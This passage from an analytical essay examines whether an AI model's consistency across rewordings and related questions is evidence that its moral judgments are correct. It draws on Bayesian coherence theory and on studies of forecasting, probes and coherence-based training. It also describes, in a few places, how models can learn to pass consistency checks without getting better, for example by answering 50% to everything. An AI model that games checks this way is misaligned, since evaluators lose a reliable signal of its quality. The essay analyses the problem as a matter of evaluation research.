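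Developers can make passing easier still by training a system on the checks, which removes conflicts whether or not it removes mistakes.

As unreliable judges pass more often, the likelihood ratio for a pass approaches 1. If reliable and unreliable judges both pass 99% of the time, a pass leaves our confidence in a judge unchanged. A failure also leaves it unchanged, although it still proves that at least one answer was wrong. Consistency checks may therefore become less useful for telling reliable judges from unreliable ones when people most want to rely on the judges.

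### Why a pass still counts for something

A pass can't be worthless if a failure would have counted against the judge. Before the test, our confidence has to equal the average of what it would be after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. With the original numbers,

0.875 × 54.3% + 0.125 × 20% = 50%.

If we start out 50% confident in an AI's judgment and failing a check would lower our confidence, passing must raise it, or our average confidence after the check would be below 50%. So it would be inconsistent to treat a failure as evidence of bad judgment and a pass as no evidence.

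The same equation explains why the rise is small. Passes are seven times as common as failures here, so a pass raises our confidence by only a seventh of what a failure lowers it, about 4 percentage points compared with 30. When we strongly expect a pass, seeing one can raise our confidence only slightly, even if a failure would have lowered it a great deal.

Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, defend coherence more strongly. They propose a new measure of coherence that tracks truth better than earlier measures, and argue that coherence is probably our best available guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. We do lack it on uncheckable questions, but the best available guide can still be a poor one. How good a guide coherence is depends on the likelihood ratio.

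### What a clean record rules out

A long record without failures does limit how inconsistent a model can be. If a model would fail a share *f* of all checks of a certain kind, the chance that it passes *n* of them, drawn at random, is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*fn*).

The chance of passing all *n* checks with a failure rate of *f* falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3. After *n* checks without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A hundred clean checks put the limit near 3%, and 300 put it near 1%. The approximation is rough when *n* is small. Madur's test of recent models used ten pairs of wordings, and ten clean checks are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

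The limit applies only to the kind of question the tester sampled. If a model keeps the same verdict across 300 rewordings of one-sentence questions, that puts no limit on how often it changes its verdict when someone retells a long quarrel. Even for the kind of question sampled, a limit of 1% may be too high for a popular chatbot, because if a million people ask it for moral advice, 1% is 10,000 people.

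More importantly, this is a limit on inconsistency, not error. As the *d*/2 argument showed, a model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate. The judge that gives animals no weight could pass three million checks, which would put its failure rate below one in a million, and still be wrong about the mice if animals do matter.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

There is a respectable argument that agreement can be powerful evidence of truth. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis discussed "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". None of them deserves much trust alone, but they could tell countless false stories, so they are unlikely to choose the same one by chance. The best explanation of their agreement is that the story is true.

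Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, derive a formula that covers this case. Let *p* be the probability that a witness makes a certain claim if it is true, and *q* the probability that the witness makes it if it is false. If the claim had a probability of *a*₀ beforehand and *n* independent witnesses make it, its probability becomes

*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀)(*q*/*p*)ⁿ).

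Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, including John. The witnesses are poor, and each names John only 20% of the time if he is guilty and 2% of the time if he is not. Before anyone testifies, there is a 1% chance that John did it. One witness against him raises this to 9%, two to 50%, and three to 91%.

This works only if each witness has some credibility. If the witnesses would name John equally often whether or not he did it, *q*/*p* is 1, and the probability stays at 1% however many of them agree. The philosopher Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that independent witnesses could establish a story even if none of them had any individual credibility. Building on an argument by Michael Huemer, Olsson (2002) proved in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that this is false under the usual definition of independence. If none of the independent reports supports the story by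 itself, their agreement doesn't support it either.

The witnesses also have to be independent, in a particular sense. In Olsson's example, Peter testifies that Robert is a professional criminal. We should then be more inclined to expect Helen to testify that Robert has a gun, because professional criminals often do. This is compatible with independence, since the connection runs through the facts about Robert. For two reports *E*₁ and *E*₂ of the same claim *A*, independence requires that

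Pr(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) = Pr(*E*₂ | *A*) and Pr(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not *A*) = Pr(*E*₂ | not *A*).

The condition is that, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one witness said does not help us predict what the other will say. It fails if the witnesses agreed on their story beforehand. Lewis pointed out that it would be absurd if liars could serve the truth by agreeing on a story.

Even partial copying removes most of the effect of a second witness's testimony. In John's case, a second independent witness raised the probability of guilt from 9% to 50%. If the second witness instead repeats the first one's testimony half the time and makes up his own mind the other half, his testimony raises the probability only to about 11%.

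### One witness, asked many times

Ten answers from one model are more like repeated testimony from one witness than testimony from ten. A lawyer who asks a witness the same question in several ways is trying to catch him in a contradiction. If he contradicts himself, the jury has reason to doubt him, but if his answers agree, the jury still has only one person's testimony.

The model's answers come from the same training, so they share whatever view that training produced. Suppose it is wrong to put down the healthy old dog, but the model's first answer was that it isn't. We should expect the same mistake when the owner rewords the question. The first answer therefore helps us predict the second even though we already know the truth, so the answers fail the condition for independence. Taking the majority of many answers reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct the shared mistake.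 This may be why so many of the wrong answers that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova examined were highly consistent.

Consistency across answers to different questions is also weak evidence that the answers are correct. A model may state a principle, apply it to fifty cases and give reasons that connect them all, but a novelist can also make fifty details fit together. Olsson notes that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality.

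Agreement also doesn't show how credible the source was to begin with. Three witnesses raised the probability of John's guilt to 91% when *q*/*p* was 0.1. If *q*/*p* is 0.8, so that each witness is only slightly more likely to name John if he is guilty than if he is innocent, three of them raise it to just 2%. Lewis sometimes wrote as though it were enough to know that the witnesses had any credibility at all. Olsson objects that we need to know how much they have to tell whether a given degree of agreement makes a story likely to be true. Nobody knows this ratio for a language model's verdicts on uncheckable questions, so a tester could measure the model's coherence precisely and still have no idea how probable its moral views are.

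### Claims that remove a conflict

Making a set of beliefs more coherent may even make it less likely to be true. The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued this in 1994 with a detective story. A detective has good evidence, including several witnesses, that a man named Dunnit committed a murder, but another credible witness claims to have seen Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, which makes his beliefs fit together much better. But the new set of beliefs is true only if all his earlier beliefs are true and Dunnit also has a twin, so it can't be more probable than the earlier set.

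The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a flaw that Luc Bovens and Olsson found in this argument. The detective has more evidence when he believes the longer list than when he believed the shorter one, so we should compare the shorter list's probability given the old evidence with the longer list's probability given all the evidence. The longer list can be more probable, because evidence of a twin may also strengthen the case against Dunnit by explaining his alibi. Klein and Warfield therefore had not shown that coherence is unconnected with truth.

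Their argument still applies when somebody adds a claim without new evidence. Suppose a model says that boiling a lobster alive is fine and that hurting an animal for a tastier dinner is wrong. When the user points out the conflict, the model adds that lobsters feel no pain. If it knows something about lobsters' nervous systems that supports this, it has evidence for the added claim, as the detective had for the twin. If it adds the claim only to remove the conflict, it has no such evidence, and the three claims are less likely to be true together than the original two. The checks would reward the model equally in both cases.

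### No score for coherence that always tracks truth

The case most favorable to coherence has witnesses who are independent and individually credible. One might expect that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of claims would then be more likely to be true. Testing this idea requires a measure of coherence. One candidate is the overlap between two claims,

Pr(*A* and *B*) / Pr(*A* or *B*).

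Two witnesses who both say that Steve did it get the maximum of 1, but so do two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a different measure,

Pr(*A* and *B*) / (Pr(*A*) · Pr(*B*)),

which gives the first pair a higher score because agreement on one name is more striking. Agreement on something that was certain anyway gets a neutral score of 1, which seems right for a judge who always says "it depends".

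In 2003, Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure based only on the claims themselves can always give the higher score to the set that is more likely to be true. Their earlier formula can be used to show why. Let two groups of three witnesses make one claim each, and let the chances before anyone testifies be as follows (the figures are invented):

| Claims | All three true | One false | Two false | All three false |
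|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% |

If *aᵢ* is the chance that exactly *i* claims are false, and *x* = *q*/*p*, then the probability that all three are true after the witnesses have testified is

*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³).

When the witnesses are only twice as likely to report a truth as a falsehood, the figure is 29% for group A and 35% for group B. When they are twenty times as likely, it is 93% for group A and 91% for group B. With good witnesses, the main risk is that a single claim is false, which is more likely in group B. With poor witnesses, there is also a serious risk that two claims are false, which is much more likely in group A. A measure based only on the claims ranks the two groups the same way whoever the witnesses are, so it gets the order wrong in one of the two situations.

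Olsson's impossibility theorem, published in 2005, needs only two witnesses who agree completely. He varies how probable their claim was before they testified. He shows that for any coherence measure whose score changes with this prior probability, the probability that the witnesses are reliable can be set so that the higher-scoring claim is less likely to be true than the lower-scoring one.

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, discuss several ways coherentists could respond, including disputing what the theorems hold fixed when they compare two sets "other things being equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is perhaps the least problematic way to challenge the theorems' premises, but someone who holds enough fixed will make coherence track truth by definition. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the formal results matter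 less to the theory of knowledge than philosophers have supposed.

The theorems also leave open the possibility that coherence is a useful rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more probable set usually scored higher on nearly all the established measures of coherence. Coherence may also sometimes be evidence that the witnesses are reliable, which is closer to what someone testing a moral judge wants to know. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that coherence is evidence of reliability on some measures in a simple case, but Schubert later proved that this holds for none of the measures in general.

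These defenses of coherence are strongest when the witnesses are independent and credible. They give much less reason to trust a thousand consistent answers from one model, because those answers share a source whose credibility is unknown.

### Starting from credible judgments

Many moral philosophers rely on coherence anyway, through a method that Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. We start with moral judgments that we have considered carefully and feel sure about, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise whichever seems less secure, and we continue until everything fits. The initial judgments already have some credibility, so coherence only has to add to it. This resembles weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen existing support but can't create it.

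This is a good reply to the argument from rival judges. If we are confident that burning a cat for fun is wrong because of what it does to the cat, we have a reason to reject the judge who gives animals no weight, however consistent that judge is. A model that agrees with us about many such cases and also passes the checks deserves more trust than one that only passes the checks, because a mistaken judge is less likely to pass a test that includes clear cases.

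Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to start from judgments like ours, since they learn from human writing, and notes that current models already judge pointless, intense pain to be bad. He also argues that people have knowledge that consistency alone can't explain. We know that the universe is billions of years old, although we could consistently believe that it began five minutes ago with every appearance of age. AI systems might also have whatever lets us reject that belief, which is a reason for some optimism. But the example also confirms that passing a consistency check isn't enough, since the belief in a five-minute-old universe would pass.

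People who start from the same judgments can also reach different reflective equilibria. Suppose Maria and Paul both believe that eating meat is fine and that it is wrong to make animals suffer for minor pleasures. They learn how factory farms work and see that the two beliefs conflict. Maria is surer that causing the suffering is wrong, so she stops eating meat. Paul is surer that eating meat is fine, so he decides that animal suffering matters less than he had thought. Both now have consistent views based on the same considered judgments, but they disagree more than before.

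If a model gets its starting points from human writing, it probably picks up some human mistakes too, and a model with better judgment than ours would have to correct them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that superintelligent systems would be free of some common human biases, such as our failure to respond to the scale of problems we can't picture, and that may be true. But when such a model rejects a judgment that nearly everyone shares, its view no longer has the support of agreement with us, and consistency can't replace that support.

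### Agreement between separately built systems

One model's answers all share a source, and an obvious remedy is to ask several models. Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several different systems and trusting them on the questions where they converge, since systems that track the truth should reach the same answers. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

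He combines this with a proposal by the AI researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving different weight to intuitions or to the simplicity of a theory. They would test which methods do best on questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best systems about questions that nobody can check. This would address both conditions for agreeing witnesses. Success on checkable questions would give each system some credibility that doesn't come from coherence, and different methods of reasoning would make the systems more independent.

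Neither condition is certain to hold. The methods that work in mathematics and forecasting may not work in ethics, where the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog raises this objection himself. He also considers that philosophical skill may not lead to a single answer, so that an ideal Kantian would be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. In that case, more capable systems might become better at defending different views without converging.

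If systems do converge, it may be because they learned from the same material. Today's leading models, though built by different companies, all train on large amounts of human writing, much of it the same. Four of the models that Wasson and colleagues tested agreed with most people, on average, about which kinds of violation are worst and least bad. They could have reached this view by recognizing a moral truth or by absorbing a common opinion. As John's case showed, agreement adds very little support even when only half of a witness's testimony is copied.

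Agreement would be stronger evidence if it contradicted the shared material. Suppose several systems, trained on different texts and by different methods, used different arguments to conclude that a practice almost everyone accepts is seriously wrong. Imitation would not easily explain this, but the systems might still share a mistake, for instance because their developers all rewarded the same style of argument. Researchers could test this by varying the training further and checking whether the systems still reached the same conclusion.

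## Whether consistency goes with correctness where answers are known

If passing consistency checks is only weak evidence of good judgment, it should also be only weak evidence of correctness on questions whose answers we know. The main evidence against this claim comes from forecasting, where researchers can score a model's consistency today and its accuracy once the events have happened.

### Consistent forecasters were more accurate

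In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues compared scores for consistency and correctness for forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles. All were about events after the models' training data ended, and the answers were known by the end of August 2024. Software combined the questions into related groups for ten consistency checks.

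They measured inconsistency by arbitrage, the profit a gambler could be sure of making by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans 60% too. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Democrats win, and the same for a Republican ticket. A gambler who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, and so gains at least 20 cents whoever wins.

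In the actual measure, the forecaster changes its price as the gambler bets, as a market would, so the profit is smaller. If it gives an event the probability *p* and the opposite event the probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For forecasts of 50% and 60% this is about 0.01, and the researchers counted 0.01 or more as a failure. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.057, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. That seems right, because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more to someone placing a bet than the difference between 40% and 50%.

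For accuracy they used the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than 0.25, since including them would have made the link with consistency look stronger. A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

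| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B* given *A*) equals Pr(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Pr(*A* and *B*) is within the limits set by Pr(*A*) and Pr(*B*) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A paraphrase gets the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Pr(*A* or *B*) is within the limits set by Pr(*A*) and Pr(*B*) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
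| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With another measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was therefore useful evidence of these forecasters' accuracy. The chess engine Leela fits the same pattern, because it became more consistent when it searched more.

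Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and can't guarantee that the correlation between consistency and accuracy will hold for later ones. They attribute part of it to better models being better at both. They also compared forecasters with one another, so their results don't show that a given forecaster's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. An earlier study by Raj and colleagues, which they cite, found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

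A check is also useless for comparing forecasters if nearly all of them pass. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on two kinds of consistency among the possible outcomes of an event, and most did very well on both.

### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

The correlation could mean that consistency improves forecasts, or only that good forecasters tend to be consistent. To find out, Paleka and colleagues used a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its forecasts so that a gambler couldn't make a sure profit by betting against them. For example, it would change 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite to about 45% and 55%. The corrected forecasts did better on the checks the program had used, but they weren't reliably better on other checks or reliably more accurate. These experiments were preliminary and covered only one small model and three of the ten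 checks.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use an example to show why correcting inconsistent forecasts may not help. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts cannot both be right, and the smallest correction makes both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it less accurate.

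Even in the unlucky case, the correction reduces the total squared error, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first gets worse. The true probabilities are consistent with one another, and it follows from geometry that moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values can't increase their total squared distance from the truth. The correction also reduces the error when a model is certain under one wording that putting down the healthy old dog would be wrong, and certain under another that it wouldn't be. Changing both answers to 50% halves the total squared error, whichever answer is right, but it doesn't help the owner decide.

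Yuan and colleagues tried correction on a newer model, GPT-5.1. The model had access to web search and forecast 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, along with related questions that another model had written. It considered each question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square), so inconsistency persisted after the models of 2024.

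The researchers then compared several ways of revising the forecasts. Their own method trained a smaller model on past questions with known outcomes. This model read GPT-5.1's forecasts for a whole group of related questions, together with its reasons, and revised them. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. In this table, a negative number is an improvement:

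| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction that removes all conflicts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove all conflicts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
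| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

The two methods that removed every conflict barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Rewarding the trained model for consistency produced no clear gain in accuracy, since the gap between 9.3% and 9.7% could easily be chance. Without GPT-5.1's reasons, the trained model stayed nearly as consistent but lost most of its advantage in accuracy.

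When the researchers rewarded only accuracy and closeness to the original forecasts, consistency violations still fell by 52% and 37%. This suggests that learning to forecast better makes a model more consistent, but that training for consistency improves forecasts much less. It also explains how Paleka and colleagues could find a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy yet gain nothing from correcting inconsistencies. In ethics, developers would have no past outcomes to train on, so they couldn't use the part of the method that worked best.

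### Using consistency to find what a model knows

Some researchers have used consistency to look for the truth inside a model. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called *activations*, which may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search* for extracting this information without knowing any correct answers.

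The method gives the model pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A *probe*, which is a simple formula, turns the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. If the probe gives *p*⁺ to the "yes" text and *p*⁻ to the "no" text, training adjusts it to make the following sum, the *loss*, as small as possible across all the pairs:

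(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first part is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second part, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, is zero when one of the numbers is 0. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy.

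Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this condition perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, and a probe that tracked the truth couldn't score any better. Yet the animal probe answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

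They also proved a version for imperfect probes, after correcting a bias in the formula. For any probe and any set of questions, subtracting both of the probe's numbers from 1 on each of those questions leaves it exactly as consistent as before but reverses its answers. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The total goes from 0.1 above 1 to 0.1 below it, and the answer changes from yes to no.

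These proofs show that mistaken probes can get a perfect score, though training might still favor correct ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice, using positive and negative movie reviews. With ordinary prompts, the method identified the sentiment well. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Many of the resulting probes detected the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

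In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and stated her opinion of each review, an opinion the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. The researchers concede that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt didn't state her answer to the question at hand. Nearly half of the probes' predictions still matched the answer she would have given, though two other methods without the consistency condition were less affected.

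Additional consistency conditions would exclude a feature like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude one like Alice's opinion. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous individuals should help a model predict human writing, and many of these belief systems are fairly consistent. Burns had suggested that only a few features would resemble truth this closely, so researchers could list them and work out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many for that. In ethics, the list might include utilitarian, Kantian and several religious belief systems, and we couldn't use consistency to decide which to believe.

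### Labels that fit together

A later method had more success. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to train models on tasks that people can't grade reliably. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, has a model label its own training examples and looks for the set of labels that fits together best. For a set *D* of examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it tries to maximize

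*U*(*D*) = *α* Σᵢ log Pr(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labeled examples) − *I*(*D*),

where *I*(*D*) counts logical conflicts between labels and *α* sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the examples are proposed solutions to math problems, each labeled true or false. A model that understands math can predict each label from the others if the labels reflect which solutions are correct, but not if they are random. The labels would also be perfectly predictable if every solution were labeled true, so the researchers added the rule that two different answers to one problem can't both be true.

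The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any conflicts. It keeps the change if the total score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Training Llama 3 models on these labels worked as well as training them on the correct ones for math solutions and TruthfulQA. It also beat training on labels from individual people at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, although the "correct" answers there were majority votes among four people. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments with a file that contained no labels, and one of them independently replicated the findings.

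Another task was to guess which of two blog posts had a male author. Five people labeled the examples with perfect consistency but were right only 60% of the time on the test examples and 54% on the training examples, where guessing gives 50%. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. Coherence therefore succeeded for the model on a task where people were consistent but hardly knew the answers.

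The method also did no better than guessing on a task that the researchers designed to make it fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and in every pair they counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. Labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent, but so would many other sets of labels, and nothing led the model to connect a poem's quality with the sun.

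The search therefore finds a concept that is already prominent in the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this with a theoretical analysis of several such methods. Its main theorem is that these methods succeed when the original model is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data. The paper also describes the whole procedure as only partly unsupervised, because the model was first trained on a large amount of text.

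If a developer used this method to label acts as right or wrong, it would probably recover the concept of wrongness most prominent in human writing. That could be valuable if most of what people write about ethics is sound. But if nearly everyone is mistaken about a practice, the correct view may be no easier for the method to find than the preference for the sun.

### Right about a case but not in every wording

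The results so far mostly concern consistency without accuracy. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, found a fair amount of knowledge in very inconsistent models. They took real or realistic cases from law, finance and medicine, had specialists establish the right answers, and asked the models about each case in dozens of ways. In one case, a person wanted to know whom to name in a small claims suit against a national chain. The questions included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Others mentioned a wrong category or stressed facts that seemed to support it.

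Nine open models answered 48% to 60% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. But they answered every version correctly for only 1.4% to 35.2% of cases. They answered 52% to 61% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model answered every version correctly for even one case.

That last result is less striking than it sounds. A case had about 63 yes-or-no versions on average, so a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would get them all right only about 4% of the time. English speakers can also answer "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" to mean either that they agree or that they disagree. Since guessing gets about 50% of yes-or-no questions right, the models' scores on them showed little knowledge.

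The multiple-choice results are better evidence. Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4 had almost the same average accuracy (58.4% and 59.7%), but Gemma got every version right in 14.2% of cases and Phi-4 in 35.2%. A tester who knew only how consistent they were could easily have thought that Phi-4 knew far more. All the models also did better when the question named the right answer, scoring 70% to 90% compared with 55% to 62% on a neutral question, so they help most when the user already suspects the truth. However, the study covers only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first.

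### Training a model on moral arguments

Unlike these experiments, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested moral judgment itself. The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping its judgments would improve too. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfill both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives.

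For each dilemma and perspective, the model wrote eight arguments. It then acted as the judge and compared every pair twice, once in each order. Training rewarded the arguments that won most often. The model learned to write more decisively, using "must" and "should" more often and making fewer concessions.

The researchers then tested it on dilemmas, posts and fables that it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Before | After |
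|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more consistent about the order of the options but no better at anything else. Training hadn't rewarded it for giving the same verdict in both orders, so this improvement probably came from its new decisiveness. The tests used some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so some of the verdict changes before training were presumably due to chance. A more decisive model will show fewer chance changes, even if its judgment is no better. In its other role, comparing the quality of two arguments, the model became less consistent. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of cases after training,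 up from 29.9%.

This kind of consistency improved even without training. When shown four arbitrary examples before each question, the original model changed its verdicts with the order only 4.3% of the time, but it cleared both sides of a quarrel in 48.8% of cases. Four carefully chosen examples reduced these figures to 2.1% and 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

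This is good evidence that one kind of consistency can improve without better moral judgment, but weaker evidence that the training made the model's judgment worse. The drop on the fables was only about three percentage points, and choosing a fable's intended moral is partly a test of reading comprehension. The model itself judged whether it had accepted a user's framing, although there was also an increase when a larger model from the same family did the judging. Accepting that framing isn't always a mistake, since users are often right about their own problems. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested only one small model and trained each version once. Two variants of the training gave similar results, but a larger model might respond differently.

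### Checks that training has favored

Training that makes models more consistent can also make a check less informative, because unreliable models learn to pass too. If 95% of reliable models pass a check, and training raises the share of unreliable ones that pass from 50% to 94%, the likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 1.9 to about 1.01.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecasting model can learn to raise its consistency score without forecasting any better. The simplest way is to answer 50% to every question, which satisfies the checks for paraphrases and negations and one of the checks on conditional probabilities. They suggest drawing at random from many kinds of checks during training, or having another AI system look for the questions on which the model is most likely to contradict itself. Either method makes it harder to pass with a simple trick, but a model whose mistakes are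 consistent could still pass.

A tester can preserve more of a check's value by keeping some types of relation out of training. New questions of a familiar type aren't enough, because a model that has learned to make the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 will do so for any event. When Paleka and colleagues corrected forecasts with some checks, performance on the others didn't reliably improve, so a tester could still have used those others to find the forecaster's remaining faults. Similarly, someone who tested the Gemma model only by swapping the options would have seen great progress, but a test with both sides of a quarrel would have shown almost none.

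Keeping a check out of training is hard. Developers who try ten versions of a model and release the one that does best on a secret check have selected for passing it, even though no version trained on it. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and discussion of them may also enter the training data of later models. Testers therefore need a supply of new relations to check and have to use each one sparingly.

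The meaning of a fall in violations also depends on what developers reward. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, violations fell by about half or a little less when training rewarded accuracy but not consistency, which is some evidence that the model had learned something about the world. Violations fell further when training rewarded consistency, but that result is harder to interpret because the model may have learned only what the researchers wanted.

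### From forecasts to moral questions

Paleka and colleagues created 3,000 consistency checks from questions about events up to 2028, and they expect consistency to indicate accuracy there, as it did on the questions they had already tested. This is a more modest inference than concluding from forecasting results that models which are more consistent about ethics are probably better at ethics. The new questions are much like the ones already tested, and in 2028 anyone can check whether the inference was right.

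Evidence from forecasting is much harder to extend to ethics. A good forecaster knows a lot about the world and reasons carefully, which makes its forecasts both accurate and consistent. Careful reasoning should also make moral judgments more consistent, but it may not make them more accurate if the model starts from the wrong principles.

The correlation varied even within forecasting. For the check on an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, although both sets covered the summer of 2024. With so few forecasters, chance may account for some of that difference. Still, if the correlation doesn't hold when the source of the questions changes, we have little reason to expect it to hold when the subject changes to ethics. Two of the three checks on conditional probabilities did well on both sets, perhaps because they are harder to pass without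 a good understanding of how events are connected. The third, which a forecaster can pass by answering 50% to everything, had correlations of only 0.20 and −0.11. Harder moral checks, such as applying a principle to cases where its implications aren't obvious, may likewise be more informative than simple rewordings.

Even a stable correlation would only let us rank models. To estimate a forecaster's accuracy from its consistency score, we need to know how accurate other forecasters with similar scores were. We don't have those figures in ethics, so the most consistent model might be right about nearly everything or just wrong less often than the others.

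The closest available test would use moral questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Researchers could measure how consistent models are on difficult cases and see whether the more consistent ones make fewer mistakes on the clear ones. A strong correlation would be encouraging, but it might not show that consistent models are also right about the difficult cases, because models have read the accepted answers to the clear questions many times and the difficult ones may have no accepted answer.
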